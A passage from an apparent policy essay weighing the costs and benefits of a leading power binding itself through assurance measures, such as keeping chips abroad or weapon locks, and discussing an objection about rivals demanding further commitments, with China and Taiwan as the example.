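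If assurance lowers the chance of a war from 5 to 3 percent, and the leader counts that war as a loss of 100, the expected benefit is 2. A leader that never intended to trample anyone loses nothing by giving up the ability to do so, but the measures themselves may still cause it losses. Keeping chips abroad might slow its research, and a faulty lock might stop it from using a weapon when it needed to. If those losses came to more than 2, it should look for a form of assurance with smaller losses.

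The objection is stronger when it concerns what the rival might ask for next. Patell and Guest worry that a leader able to bind itself could face pressure to make other commitments, including unreasonable ones. China might want a binding promise about Taiwan as well as one about its own survival. A leader could reasonably refuse the promise about Taiwan and still offer the one about survival, since a rival that is sure of its survival has much less reason to risk a nuclear war.
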